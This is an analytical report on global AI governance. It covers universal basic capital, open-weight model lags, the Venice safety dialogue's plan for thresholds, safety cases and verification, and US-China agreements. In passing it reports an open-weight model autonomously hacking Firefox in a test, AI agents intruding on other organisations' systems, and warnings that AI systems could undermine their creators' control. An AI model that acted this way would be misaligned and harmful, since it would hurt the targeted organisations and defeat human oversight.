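**Compensating people harmed by AI** falls to nation-states, which run the courts and collect taxes. The institute's own remedy for lost work is also national. Its plan, "universal basic capital," would give every citizen an equity share through savings and investment accounts. The institute prefers this to a basic income because shares can grow in value, while a welfare payment doesn't change who owns capital. It notes that the richest tenth of Americans own 93 percent of equities, and argues that the public has a claim on AI's profits because companies trained their models on the public's data.

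A national scheme cannot deliver everything that argument calls for, because the data came from people all over the world. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports that AI has users in nearly 150 countries, but that two countries largely control the infrastructure. If a model running in Virginia replaced call-centre workers in Manila, the Philippines could tax the service when local firms bought it, but it could not give its workers a share of the American company's profits. Blake and Gilman leave redistribution to nations, so their scheme would not help these workers either.

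A single capable state can **evaluate a frontier model before release**. China already requires providers of generative AI to pass a security assessment and file documents with its internet regulator before they launch a service to the public. According to *Solutions for frontier AI safety*, 988 services had completed the filing by the end of June 2026. These rules show that a state can make companies submit to checks before release, but they are weaker evidence that it can detect dangerous abilities, because they grew largely out of concern about data and political content.

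Subsidiarity also assigns a job based only on who is able to do it, but the main difficulty here is governments' incentives. The country where a company builds a model gets much of the profit, while the harm from a model that helps hackers could fall anywhere, so that country's government may test less strictly than the rest of the world would like. Testing can stay national, but it needs common standards and some way for other governments to see the results.

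A single government can contain a dangerous open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, by stopping the developer before publication. After publication, copies may be anywhere, and no institution, national or planetary, can recall them all, so subsidiarity doesn't help in choosing one for the task.

At that point a model does begin to resemble a virus, since it is very easy to copy and can cross any border. But someone still has to run it, and the best models need a lot of hardware. The makers of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in December 2026, describe it as "3T-class", meaning it has roughly three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, these would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Governments could therefore ask companies that rent out chips to watch for misuse.

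Cost alone won't keep attackers out. Epoch AI's researchers tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received. Bogaart and colleagues describe how the model worked backwards from the fixes and broke into six recent versions of the browser, without human help and for about $1,000 per version. It built web pages that could steal files from a visitor's computer. The researchers ran the test offline and could not repeat the result with Chrome. A planetary agency could do little about this weakness, but software companies could shorten the delay before fixes reach users.

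### Would an agreement among a few states be enough?

If so few countries host frontier developers, an agreement may work without the others. *Global, selective, or both?*, a paper on cooperation in AI governance, argues that worldwide cooperation deals best with harms that cross borders, but that a smaller group can still reduce them. The United States and China together have about 82 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's count, and their companies make the strongest models. For closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, these two governments could control most of what matters today.

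Monitoring only the largest data centers would not be enough to enforce such an agreement. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the sixty or so largest, three of them in China, account for only about 27 percent of the world's AI computing power. Inspectors would also have to track chips at many smaller sites.

Because of open-weight models, whether AI is a planetary problem depends on what the agreement covers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined benchmark. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag in cybersecurity is longer than Kimi's overall lag.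 In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM 5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Judging by the lags at release that Raschka reports for several leading models, an agreement that restricted only closed models would therefore provide roughly two to six months before anyone could download a comparable model, and perhaps a little longer in cybersecurity. That is long enough to patch a browser but probably too short to train a hospital system's staff or replace old industrial equipment. The real warning time may be somewhat longer because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Governments could use that extra time only if they had access to models before release.

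The short lag doesn't by itself show that every country must join. Kimi and GLM are Chinese and Ergo is American, so the same two governments could extend their agreement to the publication of weights. This would mean giving up some benefits, since open models win users abroad for both countries' companies and let poorer countries run AI without renting it from a foreign firm. The agreement would also weaken with time. Epoch AI finds that the computing power the world adds each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even if the two countries kept their share, the amount elsewhere would grow quickly, and a developer there might eventually train a model as strong as today's. One such release could undo every other country's restraint, as one hidden outbreak can in a pandemic, though for now only a few governments could allow such a release.

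### The case for treating AI as a global commons

In *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health*, Creutzig, Denton and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that the world should govern AI as a global commons. They sort its risks into social, planetary and safety domains and call for coordinated action in all three. They trace many of the risks to common causes, including the pursuit of monopoly power through AI and a media environment full of AI. Under their proposal, regulators would act on data, energy and computing power. They also call for limits on agentic AI (systems that act on their own) and incentives for social media algorithms that reduce polarisation.

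"Commons" is an odd word for AI. It usually refers to places outside any country's borders, such as the high seas and Antarctica. The New Institute's *Planetary Commons* (2024) presents a proposal to extend the term to all the natural systems that keep the Earth stable, wherever they lie. A frontier model fits neither meaning, since a company owns it, decides who may use it and keeps it in a particular building. It would be more accurate to say that AI can damage commons, such as the atmosphere and perhaps public debate, than to call AI a commons. National governments already control two of the paper's three regulatory levers, energy and computing power.

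Creutzig and colleagues are more persuasive on how the risks reinforce one another. Racing for a monopoly may lead a company to use more electricity and cut its safety tests short, and separate regulators for energy and safety would each see only part of the problem. This is an argument against Blake and Gilman's plan for one expert agency per problem. National governments are better placed to handle connected risks, because a single cabinet is already responsible for energy, employment and security.

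## Coordination on AI between China and the West

The United States and China could together restrain most frontier AI, but each fears that the other would use a pause to get ahead. The Berggruen Institute's most direct involvement in this problem came in September 2024, when Chinese and Western scientists met at its Venice house, the Casa dei Tre Oci, and called AI safety a global public good. Two years later, Gardels asked whether open societies could control AI at all.

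### The Venice meeting

The meeting, on 5–8 September, was the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series for senior scientists and governance experts. Diplomats call such unofficial exchanges Track 2. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes them as channels where academics and former officials can explore subjects that governments cannot or will not discuss in public.

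The Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting with the institute, according to the organisers' own account, International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The Forum began as a project of FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, and became independent in the second half of 2024, as FAR.AI explains in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

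Three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed the resulting statement: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, who took part remotely. Other signatories included the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the institute's president, Dawn Nakagawa. On the second day the scientists presented their proposals to policymakers.

Nakagawa's signature shows that the institute's leadership supported the statement, and the meeting shows that the institute could offer a place where both sides were willing to talk, but neither shows that the institute shaped the text. The organisers list no role for the institute in the two earlier meetings, and their partners for the next one, in Shanghai in July 2025, were two Chinese research institutes. Such meetings can also take place outside Venice. Singapore hosted its second scientific exchange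 on AI safety in May 2026, and *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists participants from Huawei and Fudan University.

In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels mistakenly places the first meeting at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The organisers and ITU place it at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. ITU dates it to 18–20 October 2023, while the organisers' page gives 31 October, which is probably when they published the statement.

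Gardels also calls the Venice statement the "first-ever consensus" among leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good. This is true only if he means the wording about public goods. The scientists at Ditchley had already called jointly for coordinated global action, and those who met in Beijing in March 2024 had agreed on "red lines" that AI developers should never cross, which Gardels summarises in the same essay. The more important advance at Venice was on enforcement, which FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* describes as the focus of the meeting.

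### How the Venice plan would work

The Beijing red lines would prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. They would also prohibit systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The Venice statement proposes a way to notice when a model is nearing one of these lines and to stop it.

Suppose a Chinese company is training a model that turns out to be good at hacking. Regulators would already have set an early-warning threshold, a level of ability somewhat below the red line. A model under the threshold would need only limited testing. Once the company's model passed the threshold, the company would have to submit a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system's design keeps the probability of harm low. Engineers already write safety cases in other safety-critical industries.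 The government could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the company trained the model further or released it.

After release, automated checks would monitor whether the safety case's assumptions still held and shut the model down if someone ran it in conditions the case did not cover.

Chinese authorities would oversee all of this, just as American authorities would deal with American companies. The proposed international body would link the national authorities and ensure that every state, at a minimum, registered models, disclosed information about them and set tripwires. It could later set common standards and penalise states that ignored them, for example by making market access conditional on compliance. Experts and safety authorities would set up incident reporting and contingency plans. In a New York Times report by Tobin, the law professor Gillian Hadfield,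 one of the signatories, explained the need for such plans by asking "who are you going to call?" if models began to improve themselves autonomously.

The United States and China would still each need a reason to believe the other's safety cases. The scientists therefore proposed funds for independent research on safety and verification, which would eventually grow to a third of all spending on AI research and development. Some of the money would pay for methods that let one state check another's claims without learning its secrets. These could include outside audits, tamper-resistant software records of what a developer did, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

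The weakest part of the plan is the requirement that developers make a high-confidence safety case. The signatories admit that nobody has yet developed the science needed to control very advanced systems. If so, no developer can honestly make such a case for those systems, and a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to halt their development. The statement does not call for a pause, but its rules might amount to one for the most capable models.

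Unlike Blake and Gilman's planetary institutions, the body would answer to states. Its members would be national authorities, and governments would keep the power to approve or stop a model. The signatories say only that states will have to go further "in the long run". Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which also depends on states, the body would be weak when a government withdraws its consent. But the Venice plan does name a form of pressure, the loss of market access, while Blake and Gilman have not named one. That loss would hurt a company that sells its models abroad. It would matter less to a company that gives its weights away, and even less between two countries that already restrict trade in each other's technology.

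### Safety and the least careful developer

Safety from an AI catastrophe is a global public good, like the financial stability that Berggruen and Gardels wanted the G-20 to help supply. If no AI system escapes control, everyone is safer, including countries that did nothing to help. AI itself is not a public good, because companies charge for it and governments can block its export. Gardels blurs this distinction when he writes of regulating AI itself, and not just AI safety, as a global public good.

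Research is the easier part of AI safety to coordinate on. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model and publishes it, every developer can use it. But everyone may wait for someone else to pay for the research, which is a good argument for the Venice funds.

Restraint is harder to coordinate. If four developers test their models thoroughly and a fifth releases one that helps terrorists make a pathogen, the first four's testing protects nobody from that pathogen. Economists call this kind of protection a weakest-link good because the least careful contributor sets the level of safety for everyone. Each developer can reasonably argue that its own restraint achieves nothing while a rival carries on.

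The agreement needs few members for now, because the least careful developer matters only if it is also capable, but open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Since safety depends on the least careful capable developer, each country also has a reason to help its rival. An American government that fears a careless Chinese release should want Chinese laboratories to have the best American safety methods, and the reverse is equally true. But methods that make a model follow instructions reliably also make it a better product, and possibly a better weapon. Governments will most readily share research that helps only with safety, such as ways to verify a test result.

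### The Pugwash precedent

Gardels compares the Dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, which grew out of a 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell. In 1957, about thirty scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Gardels credits the conferences with influencing treaties that limited nuclear testing, the spread of nuclear weapons and missile defences, as well as the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

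The comparison with Pugwash is fair in that scientists who trust one another can work out what is technically possible before their governments are ready to negotiate. It is much harder to say how much Pugwash did to bring about the treaties. The test ban came in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis had given Washington and Moscow a strong reason of their own to agree.

Nuclear weapons were also easier to bring under a treaty than AI is. Governments owned them, whereas private companies build most frontier AI and compete for customers. Other countries could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes. A data centre training a dangerous model looks much the same from outside as one doing ordinary work, so the Venice scientists had good reason to emphasize verification so heavily.

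Gardels also places his hopes in "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside. But some signatories had a stake in the technology. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, then chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed in Venice, and Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed the Beijing red lines. Their participation was useful because an agreement that developers reject will achieve little, but a scientist's signature does not bind an employer. Zhipu's GLM 5.3 later broke into several versions of Firefox in a test. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that AI agents operated by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems in 2026.

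### Does China control AI better?

By September 2026, Gardels doubted that the West could do its part. *Why China Will Rule AI* (Gardels, 2026) uses "rule" to mean "govern" and argues that China is better able to keep AI under control, whoever builds the best models. Gardels writes that warnings from scientists and the pope have had no effect, that legislators are slow, and that people suspect company bosses who ask for regulation of wanting to shut out competitors. He thinks no institution in an open society has the authority to impose control, so the best such a society can hope for is that the companies slow down on their own.

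In China, by contrast, the Communist Party has that authority and intends to use it. Gardels cites an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, on the threats AI poses to political and ideological security and to computer networks, and the threats it poses in espionage and military struggle. Gardels writes that for Beijing, aligning AI with humans means aligning it with the Party. In the essay, he returns to his 2012 comparison of a gridlocked West with a China that can act.

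Chen's list is also the best evidence that Party control of AI doesn't amount to safety for everybody else. The threats Gardels describes are to China or to the Party's rule. Some of them also concern other countries, since a system that escaped human control would endanger the Party too, and Chen, like Western officials, worries about automated hacking. But a model that refuses to criticise the Party might still help someone attack a hospital in Brazil. The minister's interest in "military struggle" could even be a reason to build more dangerous systems.

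Open-weight models widen the gap. Another Gardels essay, *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, calls it a paradox that China, a closed society, is winning users around the world with open models while the United States, an open society, mostly sells closed ones. The Party could stop a company from publishing a dangerous model, but it has a reason not to because open models bring China soft power.

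The Party can order a laboratory to keep its AI system under control, but the Venice signatories, who included Chinese scientists, said that the science for doing so did not yet exist.

Gardels's other premise, that open societies have no authority over AI, is too strong. The European Union has a binding AI Act, which its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considers sufficient to deal with rogue systems. The American government has also used its power, though not always for safety. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for testing, and lifted the block on 11 October 2026. If the government can forbid companies to share models with a safety tester, it could presumably also require them to do so.

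Washington, then, seems to lack the will to act more than the power. Hendrix found that in five differently worded polls, between 55 and 77 percent of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Trump rejected a slowdown because, he said, America was ahead of China and "whoever wins AI, wins". Gardels is right that strong public feeling has produced little binding federal action. Still, American voters can replace a government that ignores them, while Chinese citizens cannot vote out the Party if it misjudges the danger.

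### Landemore and Tang's stag hunt

The day after Gardels's essay, Noema published a more hopeful argument by two outside contributors, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) starts from two linked races, one between companies and one between Washington and Beijing. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

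Landemore and Tang think these races are closer to a "stag hunt" than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people think of them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. They would all rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts the others will stay. In this comparison, the stag is a pace of development slow enough to be safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

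Suppose a share of the stag is worth four hares. A hunter with one companion should stay if he thinks the chance that the companion will stay is above one in four. With ten companions who decide independently, each must be about 87 percent likely to stay for the chance that they all stay to reach one in four. An agreement between two governments therefore requires far less confidence in each party than one among eleven, which is a reason to start soon, before more countries can build frontier models.

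Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion. They need a way to verify that others are keeping to the pace, and a witness all sides believe. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. But a laboratory that hires its own evaluators and sets its own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. Even assurance between companies is hard to arrange. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI had nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models.

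Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments. Landemore had described how to create one in August, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Popular chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months. People would then discuss and revise the draft online. Later, local and national assemblies would feed into a global assembly convened by the UN. The global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the draft. Landemore admits that the result would be no more enforceable than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many of its signatories violate.

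Parts of this have precedents. In 2022 Meta convened nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality online. In 2023 Anthropic and a partner trained a model on principles drawn from about 1,000 Americans, and in some areas its answers were less biased than the standard model's. These trials show that companies can collect considered opinions on a large scale, but not that they will act on them. Landemore complains that Anthropic wrote its 2026 constitution for its model Claude without public input. The first stage would also depend on the companies that the assembly is meant to restrain, and on models whose apparent values are often more secular or individualist than those of the people whose views they would summarise.

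The assembly's members could say what pace of AI development they consider acceptable, but they could not tell whether a data centre was secretly training a larger model. They would need expert inspectors, and both governments would have to let the inspectors in. The assembly might help most by choosing the evaluators and setting the thresholds, instead of leaving both to companies. Beijing would also have to let Chinese members speak freely, or Washington would not believe them.

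The argument for coordination depends on the race being a stag hunt, in which each side gains most if both cooperate. A leader who believes that winning would bring lasting dominance will prefer winning to cooperating, and proof that his rival has slowed down gives him another reason to speed up. Trump's remark about winning suggests that he may see the race this way. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead could also ruin the side that holds it. This will persuade only people who think catastrophe is fairly likely, so joint scientific findings about the danger may have to come before any witness can help.

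Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* argues instead that discussion of AI and democracy has focused too narrowly on deliberation and selection by lot. It proposes starting from "contentious publics". Unions, campaigners and voters can pressure a government in ways a non-binding assembly cannot, but they do so country by country and could make a common international position harder to reach.

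### What governments have done

At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists warned that some AI systems could already undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They called for "global verifiable red lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification, and presented their statement to senior Chinese officials. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, again called for an international body, this time to set standards for containing models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents. They were still asking two years after Venice, which suggests that governments had carried out little of the plan. Some experts do not share their alarm. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has attributed the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures.

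China has meanwhile pursued its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025. Details and timelines were still vague at that point, according to *Special Edition*, an issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China. After another round of conferences, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) described a Chinese ambition to build an alternative institutional structure for governing AI. The Venice plan needs American and Chinese safety authorities in the same body. A Chinese-led organisation without the United States could help its members regulate AI, but it could not give China or the United States assurance about the other's AI.

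The two governments have made more progress directly. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This is a partial answer to Hadfield's question about whom to call. It is not evidence that the Dialogues or the institute brought about the agreement, since intrusions by AI agents that year had given both governments their own reasons to act.

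BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Just before the meeting, the US had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. This mix of cooperation and competition resembles the partnership of rivals that Gardels and Berggruen proposed in 2019, in which the rivals cooperate on a shared danger while competing openly.

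The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is broader than the understanding Xi reached with President Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because a commander counts as involved whether they approve a list of targets in seconds or examine each target for an hour. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.
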